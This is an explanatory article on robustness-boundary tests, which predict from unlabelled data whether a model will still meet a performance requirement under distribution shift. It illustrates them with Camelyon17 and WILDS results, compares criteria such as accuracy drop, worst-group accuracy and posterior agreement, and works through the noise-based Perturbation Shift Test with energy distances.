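# Robustness-boundary tests for predicting when a model will perform worse on a new dataset

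## Reference data, new data and the question the test answers

A robustness-boundary test checks whether a new dataset lies in the region where a machine-learning model still meets a performance requirement that people can understand, for instance that accuracy may fall by at most five percentage points. Someone runs the test before relying on the model with the new data. These data usually come without labels (the correct answers), so the tester cannot count the model's mistakes. Betthauser, Chajewska and colleagues, working at Microsoft, named the test in *Discovering Distribution Shifts using Latent Space Representations* (2022). They set the boundary by adding noise to the original data until a performance check fails; other researchers set it in other ways.

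The Camelyon17 data, for example, are scanned slides of lymph-node tissue from breast cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, cut 50 of these slides into about 450,000 small square patches. They trained a classifier on patches from three of the hospitals to tell whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. On unused patches from those three hospitals, the classifier was right 93.2% of the time, averaged over ten training runs. Its accuracy was 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth, where guessing would score 50%. The fourth hospital's figure is somewhat inflated because Koh and colleagues used that hospital's labels to decide when to stop training. A rerun in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) chose its model using only the training hospitals, and scored 96.6% on those, 78.7% at the fourth hospital and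 67.3% at the fifth.

The fifth hospital would want to know this before it adopts the classifier. To measure accuracy, it needs labels, which here are tumour outlines that a pathologist has drawn on the slides by hand. Only 50 of the 1,000 slides in the full Camelyon17 collection have such outlines. Because labels are so scarce, the practical problem is how much one can learn from the images alone.

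### Datasets, embeddings and distributions

The *reference dataset* is the data developers used to train or validate the model, and they know how well the model performs on it. The *candidate dataset* is the new data someone wants to use the model on. In the example, patches from the first three hospitals are the reference dataset and patches from the fifth are the candidate dataset.

Most of the tests compare embeddings instead of raw inputs. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent an input internally. A Camelyon17 patch has 96 by 96 pixels in three colours, or 27,648 numbers, and the network that Betthauser and colleagues trained on these patches turns each one into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. Inputs that the model treats as similar get embeddings that lie close together. Comparing embeddings also allows the same procedure to work for images, text or molecules,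 as long as some model produces embeddings for them.

Closeness in this sense may not reflect the property that matters to the user. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) examined ten large pathology models on 2,000 patches from five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch, it counted how many of the 50 nearest embeddings shared the patch's cancer type and how many shared its medical centre. In nine of the ten models, more neighbours shared the medical centre than the cancer type. A simple classifier using the embeddings of one model, Phikon-v2, identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%. Data from two hospitals can therefore be far apart in a model's embeddings largely because their laboratories stain tissue differently, and that distance alone is not enough to predict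 whether the model will miss tumours.

No two datasets are identical, even when they come from the same hospital in the same week. The important question is whether the same process produced them. Statisticians describe such a process by a probability distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability of an input x occurring with its correct label y. Datasets drawn from the same distribution differ only by chance. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the distributions that produced the reference data and the candidate data.

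### Kinds of shift

The distribution p(x, y) can be factored as p(x) p(y | x), where p(x) is how often each input occurs and p(y | x) is how likely each label is for a given input. It can also be factored as p(y) p(x | y), where p(y) is how common each class is and p(x | y) is how inputs are distributed within each class. Three kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

- **Covariate shift** changes the inputs, p(x), and leaves the labelling rule p(y | x) alone. A new scanner alters the colours of the slides, but a pathologist would still outline the same cells.
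- **Label shift** changes the class proportions, p(y), while each class keeps its appearance. A hospital with sicker patients produces more tumour patches that look like everyone else's. The effect can be large: Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, calculated that dividing Camelyon17 by whole slides would leave parts with anywhere from 0.1% to 83% tumour. Koyun and the WILDS team both avoid this by making half of the patches tumour.
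- **Concept shift** changes the labelling rule p(y | x) itself. If pathologists begin to count isolated tumour cells as tumour, an unchanged image gets a new label. When nothing else changes, the unlabelled images look exactly as before, and no comparison of inputs can reveal the shift.

Real shifts often mix these. To separate them, Koyun moved classifiers between the five Camelyon17 hospitals, in all 20 directed pairings, while keeping the definition of tumour the same. A second set of experiments moved classifiers between different pathology tasks, so the tissue, the laboratory and the meaning of a positive label all changed together.

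Koh and colleagues classify shifts by the source of the data, or *domain*, such as a hospital, a camera or a country. Training data are a weighted mixture of domains. With *new domains*, the candidate data come from sources that had no weight in training, like the fifth hospital. In a *subpopulation shift*, the sources are familiar but their proportions change, and performance on a small group can decide the result. For example, a classifier of toxic online comments was right on 92.2% of comments overall but only 56.0% in the demographic group where it did worst. A single shift in this classification can combine several types from the other one, since a new hospital may bring a new scanner, sicker patients and different labelling habits all at once.

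### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Someone who receives a candidate dataset can ask whether the data have changed, how accurate the model is now, and whether that accuracy is still good enough. Monitoring teams often ask only the first question because they can answer it without labels. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that detecting a shift does not show how it affects the model.

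In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested for shift between hospitals in the Camelyon17 dataset, using PathGen-CLIP, a pathology model that had not been trained on it. They took the first three hospitals as the reference and applied four standard measures of shift to batches from the other two. All four measures flagged both hospitals. By Mahalanobis distance, which scales each difference by the normal spread of the data, batches from the fourth hospital were about 130 times as far from the reference as ordinary batches from the reference hospitals were, and batches from the fifth were about 270 times as far.

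Guan and Zhou scored the model by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random tumour patch above a random normal one. AUC fell by about 0.25 at the fourth hospital but rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the fifth, even though the fifth was more distant. The classifiers of Koh and colleagues did much worse at the fifth hospital than at the fourth. Koh and colleagues measured accuracy rather than AUC, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. Whether a shift does harm depends on the model as well as on the data, so the question of whether a hospital is too different can only be answered for a particular model.

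Measuring accuracy is also a separate task from deciding whether it suffices. The fall from 93.2% to 84.9% at the fourth hospital is 8.3 points, which is acceptable to a clinic that tolerates a loss of ten points but not to one that tolerates five. A rough estimate can be enough for the decision. If accuracy lies somewhere between 50% and 70% and the requirement is 88%, the model falls short whatever the exact figure is.

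### What a two-sample test can tell

The classical way to test whether the data has changed is a two-sample test. It assumes that both datasets come from the same distribution and measures the difference between them, such as the distance between their average embeddings. The tester then pools the datasets and repeatedly splits the pool at random into two sets of the original sizes, measuring the difference each time. The p-value is the share of random splits with a difference at least as large as the original one. If it falls below a chosen threshold, usually 0.05, chance is a poor explanation for the original difference and the tester declares a shift.

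This procedure doesn't take the model's mistakes into account, so a change in background colour counts as much as a change in the look of tumour cells if both move the data equally far. The result also depends on sample size, because the test detects differences of no practical importance when there is enough data and misses serious ones when there is little.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) found both effects in *Failing Loudly*, an early and influential comparison of such tests. They applied ten simulated shifts to handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), with samples of 10 to 10,000 images. The best method compared the classifier's output probabilities on the two datasets. It detected 19% of the shifts with 10 images and 79% with 10,000. With 10 images, it detected moderate rotation, displacement and zoom in only 30% of trials, although these changes lowered accuracy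 on the digits.

They also found shifts that did no damage. The standard division of MNIST into training and test images is supposed to be random, but the tests detected a difference between the two sets. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and a direct comparison of the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Classifiers still read the test digits well. In COIL-100, a set of photographs of objects from all sides, the tests correctly detected the difference between views from the front half-circle and views from the back, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

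Rabanser and colleagues therefore proposed a way to tell "malignant" shifts from "benign" ones. They train a second classifier to separate new images from old, then have a person label the images it most confidently assigns to the new set. If the original model does badly on those images, the shift is probably harmful. This still required labels, but a hundred to a thousand times fewer than there were images in the sample.

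Newer methods still have this difficulty. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, compared shift detectors on 14 datasets, counting a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 points. One modern two-sample test raised an alarm in every trial on five of the seven datasets with harmless shifts. One of the five was Adult Income, a set of census records on which the model's accuracy had risen by 9.4 points.

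### The robustness-boundary question

Write M(P) for the model's performance on data from the reference distribution P, and M(Q) for its performance on data from the candidate distribution Q. A *performance criterion* names the measured quantity and the lowest acceptable value, c. Given labelled data from P and only unlabelled data from Q, the question is:

*Is M(Q) at least c?*

Often c is M(P) minus the largest drop that the user will accept. The robustness boundary is the edge of the region containing all distributions for which the answer is yes. A shift is *harmful* if it moves the data across this boundary and *harmless* if it doesn't, however easy the shift is to detect.

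Nobody can compute M(Q) directly without labels from Q, so every practical test uses a computable substitute. A common choice is a *distance threshold*, the largest acceptable distance between reference and candidate data. The region of datasets that pass the test will then differ from the region where the model meets the criterion, and the test is wrong wherever the two disagree. The error is a *false alarm* if the test predicts failure but the model meets the criterion, and a *false clearance* if the test predicts success but the model fails.

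A two-sample test does not limit these errors, because its 5% error rate covers only the case in which nothing has changed. The test is statistically correct when it detects the leaning sixes in MNIST, but anyone who withdraws the model because of that detection has acted on a false alarm.

False alarms and false clearances also have different consequences. After a false alarm at the fifth hospital, pathologists label slides unnecessarily or a useful classifier goes unused. After a false clearance, the classifier goes into use and misses tumours, and without labels the error may stay hidden for a long time. When data arrive continuously, the delay before a shift is detected also matters. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) aims to catch harmful shifts quickly while limiting false alarms.

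Adjusting a test's threshold cannot fix some errors. Suppose Guan and Zhou's model may lose at most 0.05 of AUC, and a tester sets a threshold on Mahalanobis distance. No threshold classifies both hospitals correctly, because the model exceeds that loss at the fourth hospital but not at the fifth, and the fourth has the smaller distance. A threshold below 130 flags both hospitals, which is a false alarm at the fifth. A threshold above 270 clears both, which is a false clearance at the fourth. A threshold between 130 and 270 clears the fourth and flags the fifth, so both results are wrong.

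### The WILDS datasets

Much of the evidence on these tests comes from WILDS, Koh and colleagues' collection of ten datasets with shifts that arise in real use, which includes their version of Camelyon17. The table shows how standard models perform with and without the shift. Higher scores are better.

| Dataset | Task | Domains | Measure | Without shift | With shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam2020 | Animal species in photographs | Cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
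| Camelyon17 | Tumour in tissue patches | Hospitals | Accuracy (%) | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| RxRx1 | Genetic treatment of cells | Laboratory batches | Accuracy (%) | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Biological activity of molecules | Molecular scaffolds | Average precision (%) | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| GlobalWheat | Wheat heads in field images | Places and times | Accuracy (%) | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| CivilComments | Toxicity of online comments | Demographic groups mentioned | Accuracy, worst group (%) | 92.2 | 56.0 |
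| FMoW | Land use in satellite images | Years and regions | Accuracy, worst region (%) | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap | Wealth from satellite images | Countries, urban or rural | Correlation, worse of urban and rural | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Amazon | Star ratings of reviews | Reviewers | Accuracy, 10th percentile of reviewers (%) | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Py150 | Next token in Python code | Code repositories | Accuracy on class and method names (%) | 75.4 | 67.9 |

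The "without shift" column means different things in different rows. For CivilComments and Amazon, it is the average over everyone, which is compared with results for the groups or reviewers on which the model does badly. For Camelyon17, it comes from the training hospitals, so the lower accuracy at the fifth hospital could be due to harder slides. When Koh and colleagues moved one of that hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so most of the loss seems to come from the shift. The cause doesn't matter for the robustness-boundary question, which is only about whether the model falls short on the new data.

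Accuracy also varies a good deal between individual models. Across the ten training runs, which differed only in their random starting point, accuracy at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The Camelyon17 model of Betthauser and colleagues scored 96.5% on its training data and 48.1% at the fifth hospital, slightly worse than guessing. A boundary calculated for one trained model may therefore not hold for another trained the same way.

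Koh and colleagues included a dataset in WILDS only if its shift substantially reduced performance. They left out several real shifts that did not, including changes of product category in Amazon reviews and of location in driving images. A detector that always raised an alarm would therefore score very well on the official splits. Researchers can use WILDS to find cases where a test misses a drop in performance, but to count false alarms they have to add harmless shifts from other sources.

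## Choosing the performance criterion and the acceptable loss

The position of the robustness boundary depends on the performance criterion, so the user has to choose one before testing. Betthauser and colleagues ask for an "intelligible" criterion but do not define the word. It can reasonably be read to mean that a user can say what the criterion measures and why the limit is set where it is. For example, a clinic might require its tumour classifier to be right on at least 88% of patches. Its reason, which other people can check and dispute, might be that below 88% its pathologists would spend more time correcting the classifier than it saves them.

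A distance threshold is much harder to justify. In one illustration, Betthauser and colleagues derive a threshold of 0.001 from a limit of 0.80 on a quantity that is easier to understand. No user could say from experience why a distance of 0.001 is tolerable and 0.002 is not, so the threshold is only as meaningful as the criterion it is derived from.

### Accuracy, drop, risk and stand-ins

An *absolute* criterion sets a minimum, M(Q) ≥ c, such as 88% accuracy, regardless of how the model performed on the reference data. Accuracy can mislead when one class is rare. If 0.1% of patches contain tumour, a classifier that labels every patch normal is 99.9% accurate but misses every tumour. For such data, the clinic should set a minimum for the share of tumours found and a maximum for the share of healthy patches wrongly flagged.

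A *relative* criterion limits the drop from reference performance by requiring M(Q) ≥ M(P) − δ, where δ is the margin. (Statisticians call a test against such a limit a non-inferiority test.) This criterion suits users who are satisfied with the model's performance on the reference data and want roughly the same performance on new data. With a margin of five points, a classifier that scores 93.2% at its training hospitals must score at least 88.2% at a new one. A classifier that scores 60% at its training hospitals needs only 55%, so a model can meet a relative criterion and still perform poorly if its reference performance was poor.

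*Risk* is the average loss, where a loss function measures how bad each prediction is. The simplest loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses this loss in its experiments on models that get worse unevenly. With this loss, risk is the error rate, so a maximum risk of 12% is the same as a minimum accuracy of 88%.

Risk is more useful when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose a missed tumour has a loss of 10 and a wrongly flagged healthy patch has a loss of 1. Two classifiers each make 100 mistakes on 1,000 patches, so both are 90% accurate. The first misses 20 tumours and wrongly flags 80 healthy patches, for a risk of (20 × 10 + 80 × 1) / 1,000 = 0.28. The second misses 80 tumours and flags 20 healthy patches, for a risk of 0.82. If the losses are right, a limit on risk can separate these classifiers even though their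 accuracy is the same. The limit is harder to explain when the loss has no everyday unit. Many developers train classifiers on cross-entropy, the average of −log of the probability given to the correct answer, and few users could justify setting its maximum at 0.35.

A *stand-in* criterion measures something other than performance on the task. Betthauser and colleagues use neighbour recall, the share of each point's nearest neighbours that survive a change to the embeddings. They chose it because it relates directly to search, where the nearest neighbours are the results a user sees. It also doesn't depend on a particular task, which helps with general-purpose embeddings whose uses the developer can't foresee. They let users substitute another performance test, and they note that the tolerable amount of shift differs between fields.

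For search, a neighbour recall of 0.80 is fairly easy to interpret, because it means that on average eight of the ten nearest items stay the same. It is much less informative about classification. If other items of the same class replace all the lost neighbours, recall falls but the classifier may be just as accurate. High recall doesn't guarantee accurate classification either, because it measures agreement with the earlier embeddings, not with the correct labels. In most of the pathology models that de Jong and colleagues examined, preserving the neighbours would preserve more information about the hospital than about the cancer.

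### What the loss is measured against

A relative criterion also needs a point of comparison, and the choice can change whether a model passes. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, give the example of a language model that scores 90 when trained and tested on domain A, but 75 when tested on domain B. A model trained on B would score only 80 there, so 5 points of the 15-point drop are due to the shift and the other 10 to B being harder.

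They call the first quantity the *source drop* and the second the *target drop*. Write SS for the score of a model trained and tested on the source domain, TT for one trained and tested on the target domain, and ST for one trained on the source and tested on the target. Then:

- source drop = SS − ST
- target drop = TT − ST
- source drop = target drop + (SS − TT)

The last term is the difference in difficulty between the domains. It can be large enough to give the two drops opposite signs. This happens with a third domain, C, where a model trained and tested on C scores 70.

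| Trained on → tested on | SS | ST | TT | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| A → C | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 |
| C → A | 70 | 85 | 90 | −15 | 5 |
| C → B | 70 | 85 | 80 | −15 | −5 |

With a five-point margin on the source drop, the model trained on A fails in domain C, even though it performs better there than a model trained for C. The model trained on C passes in domain A, even though a model trained on A would score five points higher there.

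Calderon and colleagues measured both drops for more than 14,000 shifts across seven language tasks and 21 models. A large source drop was often due to the new domain being harder. The two drops have the same average when every domain serves as both source and target, so the distinction matters most when judging a single shift, as someone with one candidate dataset must.

That person usually can't calculate the target drop, because training the second model requires labelled target data. The two drops also inform different decisions. A user who needs a score of 85 should reject the model in domain B whatever the reason for its 75, and can tell from the target drop that retraining on B would not be enough either. A user choosing between the current model and a retrained one cares mainly about the target drop.

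The difficulty of the new data can also affect where to set an absolute limit. Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021), in *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness*, a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory for the US Department of Defense, advise evaluators to decide what performance to require on shifted data and suggest that they may require less when the shift is larger. Requiring less makes sense if every available alternative would also do worse on the new data, but it makes less sense if the limit is based on the consequences of mistakes, since a missed tumour is just as dangerous when the slide comes from an unfamiliar scanner.

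### A weak model has little to lose

In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict the paths of road users for self-driving cars. They trained the models on part of a set of about 45,000 recorded scenes and held out scenes that were unusual in one respect, such as traffic danger or road layout. They scored each model in two ways.

- **Quality** compares the model's errors with those of a naive baseline, a small network that sees only the car's own past path and no map or other road users.
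- **Stability** compares the model's errors with those of the same model when the scenes are divided at random, so that there is no deliberate shift.

A limit on the drop from reference performance resembles a limit on stability, and Navarro and colleagues warn that a weak model can score well on stability because it has little performance to lose. Each of their scores is a ratio of the reference's error to the model's error, combined over familiar and held-out scenes and averaged over five error measures, so a score above 1 means the model has lower error than the reference. Averaged over their three kinds of shift, the naive baseline has the highest stability of the five models (1.03) and the lowest quality (1.00, by definition). AutoBot, a much better predictor, has the lowest stability (0.84) and the second-highest quality (2.28).

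A limit on the relative increase could mislead a user, as the dangerous-traffic test shows. The share of scenes in which AutoBot's predicted paths came within 25 centimetres of another road user rose by 45%, from 2.2% to 3.2%. For Wayformer, a larger model, the share rose by 27%, from 5.2% to 6.6%. A rule that allows a relative increase of at most 30% would reject AutoBot and accept Wayformer, even though Wayformer's predicted paths come that close about twice as often.

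Difficulty causes the same problem for stability as it does for the source drop. The best of the naive baseline's predicted paths ended an average of 7.7 metres from the true position on the held-out road layouts and 10.7 metres from it under the random division. The held-out roads are mostly straight, which probably makes them easier for a model that has no map.

Requiring a minimum performance c as well as a maximum drop δ, so that M(Q) ≥ max(c, M(P) − δ), keeps weak models from passing. If users have no natural value for c, they can require the model to beat a simple baseline by some amount, but then they have to choose the baseline, which Navarro and colleagues regard as an open problem. A rule that assumes constant speed is easy to understand but too weak for an informative comparison, while a small trained network is stronger but harder to interpret.

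### Averages and worst groups

All the criteria so far average over the candidate dataset, so an acceptable average can hide a group for which the model fails. Suppose a hospital has two groups of patients and allows a drop of five points.

| | Share of patients | Reference accuracy | Candidate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Group 2 | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Average | | 94.5% | 90.5% |

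The average falls by four points, which is within the five-point margin, so the model passes even though it now does no better than chance for one patient in ten. In general, if performance on everyone else stays the same, a margin of δ allows a group that makes up a share w of the data to lose up to δ / w. Here that is 5 / 0.1, or 50 points.

Average accuracy can also fall when accuracy does not fall in any group. If accuracy stays at 95% for one group and 80% for the other, but the second group grows from 10% to 60% of patients, the average drops from 93.5% to 86%. The model then fails a test that allows a five-point loss.

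A *worst-group* criterion avoids both problems by requiring every group to meet the limit. Koh and colleagues score their toxic-comment classifier by its worst group. Brown and colleagues recommend measuring performance on subsets of the test data, particularly when nobody knows how common each condition will be in use. But someone has to name the groups in advance and collect enough labels for each. With 100 labelled patients in a group and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or three percentage points, so chance alone could easily produce a measured drop of five points. The lowest result among many small groups will often be low partly by chance.

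Sometimes nobody has defined the groups. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, looked for them automatically in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, using 36 language models from five families. For each model, they clustered questions on which it gave similar probabilities to possible answers, and measured its accuracy in each cluster. They summarised the results in a score called Harmony. For k clusters with shares wᵢ and accuracies aᵢ, and an overall accuracy of μ:

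Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ) / b)²)

pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼKⱼ

H = −(Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log k

Kᵢ is close to 1 when a cluster's accuracy is near the average and close to 0 when it is far from it. The scale for this distance, b, is based on the typical spread of the accuracies. H is an entropy, with a maximum of 1 when all the pᵢ are equal, and it approaches 0 when one cluster dominates.

Harmony, which measures how evenly a model performs, varied considerably between benchmarks. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues removed questions that were very similar to others, scores on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) changed little, while scores on PubMedQA (biomedical research questions) often shifted significantly. However, they removed a larger share of questions, up to half, from benchmarks with low Harmony, which would by itself move those scores more. In two OLMo 2 models, Harmony rose over much of training while average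 accuracy barely changed, so an average can also hide this kind of improvement.

However, Harmony can't replace a worst-group limit. Because b grows with the spread, the score depends little on the size of the gaps. If a model gets everything right in one half of a benchmark and everything wrong in the other, the two halves are equally far from the average and H is 1, the best possible score. Uzunoğlu and colleagues present Harmony as a supplement to accuracy and per-cluster results, and they warn that it depends on how the clusters are drawn.

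### The objection from posterior agreement

Carvalho, Torcinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, argue that a measure of robustness should depend only on how a model responds to a shift, not on how well it does the task. A classifier that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly robust in this sense, since no shift can change its output. So is a classifier that is always right. The two classifiers differ greatly in accuracy, which the researchers take as evidence that accuracy mixes robustness with skill.

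Their alternative, posterior agreement, takes two versions of the same N inputs, such as photographs before and after a disturbance, and compares the probabilities that the model gives to the K classes:

PA = max over β ≥ 0 of (1/N) Σᵢ log(K Σⱼ pᵢ(j) p′ᵢ(j))

Here pᵢ(j) and p′ᵢ(j) are the probabilities of class j for the two versions of input i, and β makes all the probabilities sharper or flatter. The score can be computed without labels, runs from 0 to log K, and is highest when the model gives the same answer to both versions every time.

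Posterior agreement can also reveal weaknesses that error counts understate. Carvalho and colleagues altered small photographs from CIFAR-10 to fool several classifiers. A network with no defences looked fairly robust when judged by the share of attacks that failed, especially when they had altered only a few of the images. It ranked much lower by posterior agreement because it stayed highly confident when its answers changed.

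A limit on the performance drop alone can accept a classifier that is useless to a hospital. For example, a classifier that calls every patch normal would score 50% at every hospital on the balanced Camelyon17 patches. Its score would never drop, so it would pass any relative criterion. Requiring an absolute minimum score as well fixes this weakness.

Carvalho and colleagues warn against using posterior agreement to measure performance. When they added adjectives that strengthened the sentiment of film reviews, a classifier got better at telling positive reviews from negative ones, but its posterior agreement fell. A user with a performance requirement would call that shift harmless. The measure also needs matched versions of each input, which a new hospital's slides usually don't provide because they come from different patients.

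Posterior agreement may be more useful earlier, when developers choose which model to deploy. Carvalho and colleagues used it in experiments with coloured digits to choose between versions of a model saved during training. The version they chose was usually more accurate on shifted test data than the version with the best validation accuracy, by as much as 16.6 points, but in a few cases it was less accurate, by up to 2.8 points.

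## Setting a distance threshold by adding noise to the reference data

A user can't measure a performance criterion on unlabelled candidate data. The Perturbation Shift Test of Betthauser and colleagues turns the criterion into a distance threshold, which the user can check without labels. The user adds more and more noise to the reference embeddings until the model no longer meets the criterion. The threshold is how far the noise had moved the embeddings just before that point. A candidate dataset farther from the reference than the threshold fails the test.

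### The steps of the test

The tester needs a performance criterion with a limit c\*, a way to measure the distance D between two sets of embeddings, and a list of rising noise levels. The procedure is then:

1. Run the model on both datasets to get the reference embeddings X and the candidate embeddings Y.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings in X at the lowest level, several times over, to make several noisy copies.
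3. Score each noisy copy against X with the performance criterion, and take the median score.
4. If the median is at least c\*, go up one noise level and repeat steps 2 and 3. Stop at the first level that fails.
5. Go back to the last level that passed, make new noisy copies and measure the distance of each from X. The median (or mean) of these distances is the threshold D\*.
6. Measure D(X, Y), and report a shift if it is greater than D\*.

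Betthauser and colleagues normalised the embeddings and made three noisy copies at each of ten noise levels from 0.01 to 1.0. The levels are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so each is about 1.67 times the one before. Steps this coarse can make the threshold too strict, because the criterion may still hold somewhere between the last level that passed and the first that failed. If the lowest level fails, the threshold is zero, and if all ten pass, the tester has to add higher levels.

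Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ in each of d coordinates moves a point by about σ√d, so a noise level of 0.1 moves a 1,024-number embedding by about 3.2 and a 300-number embedding by about 1.7. Nobody has to decide which of these distances is acceptable, because the performance criterion determines when to stop increasing the noise.

They ran this test only on datasets of fewer than 10,000 points. The test compares every point with every other, and one comparison of two sets of 9,797 satellite-image embeddings took about 228 seconds. Using a small random subsample would be faster but could make the threshold too large for the full dataset, because points in a smaller sample usually lie farther apart, so it takes more noise to change which ones are nearest.

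The method adds noise to the embeddings rather than to the images or sentences they represent. The description published with the code, Microsoft's *Discovering Distribution Shifts using Latent Representations* (2022), instead gives the example of perturbing a sentence by changing some of its words. Changing inputs this way would give embeddings that the model really produces, whereas adding noise can create embeddings that no input would produce. Noise is much easier to apply, though, because the same method works for text, images and molecules.

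### Neighbour recall

The default criterion is neighbour recall. To calculate it, number the reference points from 1 to n. Let Nₖ(i) be the set of the k points nearest to point i in the original embeddings, and let N′ₖ(i) be the same set in the noisy copy. Then:

recall = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nₖ(i) ∩ N′ₖ(i)| / k

If a point's five nearest neighbours are items 4, 9, 12, 30 and 41 before the noise is added, and items 4, 9, 12, 30 and 77 afterwards, the point scores 4/5. Recall is the average of these scores and must stay at or above the limit, for example 0.80.

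The formula only makes sense if point i is the same item in both sets. This is true of a noisy copy, since each of its points came from a particular reference point. But in a candidate dataset such as the fifth hospital's, no patch corresponds to patch 12 of the reference, and the two datasets may differ in size. The tester therefore can't calculate the candidate's recall and compare it with 0.80.

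A distance between distributions doesn't need this pairing, because it compares the two sets of points as wholes. Noisy copies have both a recall and a distance, so the test can use them to find the distance that corresponds to a recall of 0.80. It then uses that distance as the threshold for the candidate. This relies on the strong assumption that a candidate is about as badly affected as a noisy copy at the same distance.

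### Energy distance

Betthauser and colleagues tried three distances. The simplest, *energy distance*, compares how far apart points are between the two datasets with how far apart they are within each one. If x and x′ are independent random points from P, and y and y′ are independent random points from Q, its square is:

D²(P, Q) = 2 E‖x − y‖ − E‖x − x′‖ − E‖y − y′‖

Here ‖x − y‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance and E stands for the average. If the two distributions are the same, a point from P is on average as far from a point of Q as from another point of P, and the terms cancel. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2012), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, state that the quantity is never negative and is zero only when P and Q are identical, provided that the average distances are finite. (They call it the energy distance without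 the square.)

They also proved that energy distance is a case of *maximum mean discrepancy*, a family of distances that machine-learning researchers had developed separately. Each member uses a different function, called a kernel, to measure how similar two points are. Some members detect differences between distributions, including harmless differences, more reliably than the usual energy distance does.

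*Local energy distance* looks only at near neighbours. Write A(X→Y) for the average distance from a point in X to its k nearest points in Y. Then:

Dₖ²(X, Y) = A(X→Y) + A(Y→X) − A(X→X) − A(Y→Y)

Betthauser and colleagues used k = 5. Their printed formula doesn't show the restriction to near neighbours in the last two terms, but it has to apply there too, with each point counted among its own neighbours. Otherwise the squared distance between two identical datasets would be negative. As k grows to the size of the dataset, the measure becomes the ordinary energy distance.

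Energy distance averages over all pairs, so a change in one small part of the data may barely affect it. Local energy distance is better at detecting such changes but, according to Betthauser and colleagues, doesn't detect changes in the overall extent of the data.

The third measure compares the shapes of the two clouds. It places a ball around each point and grows all the balls at the same rate. As the balls meet, separate clusters merge, and loops and hollow spaces appear and later fill in. A *persistence diagram* records the radii at which each of these features appears and vanishes. The tester then compares the two clouds' diagrams using the sliced Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart they are along many directions and averages the results. This measure captures both small and large features but is slow. On handwritten digits it took about 29 times as long as local energy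 distance, compared with about four times for ordinary energy distance. The diagram also depends only on distances within a dataset, so shifting the whole cloud leaves it unchanged, even if every point ends up on the wrong side of a classifier's decision boundary.

### An example with four points

Suppose each embedding is a single number and the reference dataset is {0, 1, 3, 7}. We use one nearest neighbour per point and a recall limit of 0.80. The nearest neighbour of 0 is 1, of 1 is 0, of 3 is 1, and of 7 is 3.

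To keep the arithmetic short, the noise in this example moves only the second point. At the lower noise level, the point moves from 1 to 1.4. It is still closer to 0 (1.4 away) than to 3 (1.6 away), and the other points' nearest neighbours don't change either, so recall is 1.0. At the higher level, it moves to 1.8, and its nearest neighbour is now 3 (1.2 away) instead of 0 (1.8 away). Recall falls to 3/4 = 0.75, and the criterion fails. The last level that passed is therefore the lower one, which gave {0, 1.4, 3, 7}.

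The threshold is that set's distance from the reference. The averages cover all 16 ordered pairs, including each point paired with itself at distance zero.

| Set compared with {0, 1, 3, 7} | Average distance between the sets | Average within the reference | Average within the other set | Squared energy distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1.4, 3, 7} (last to pass) | 2.875 | 2.875 | 2.825 | 0.05 |
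| {0, 1, 3, 8} (candidate) | 3.125 | 2.875 | 3.25 | 0.125 |

When each data point is a single number, the squared energy distance is easier to compute as twice the area under the squared difference between the two cumulative distribution curves, which show the share of points at or below each value. Moving one of four points by 0.4 separates the curves by 1/4 over a length of 0.4, so the squared distance is 2 × (1/4)² × 0.4 = 0.05. Moving the point by 1 instead gives 2 × (1/4)² × 1 = 0.125.

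The candidate {0, 1, 3, 8} is beyond the threshold, so the test rejects it. But if 8 is the counterpart of 7, every point still has the same nearest neighbour and recall is 1.0, so the rejection is a false alarm by the criterion that set the threshold. The threshold came from moving the second point, which sits between two others and can't move far without changing a nearest neighbour. The candidate moves the last point, which is so isolated that it can move a long way without changing any.

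A finer list of noise levels wouldn't help. The second point changes neighbours just after it passes 1.5, so even with very small steps the threshold could not rise above 2 × (1/4)² × 0.5 = 0.0625, half the candidate's distance. Adding 0.2 to every reference point also produces a false alarm, because the squared distance is 0.1 even though the gaps between points, and therefore the neighbours, stay the same.

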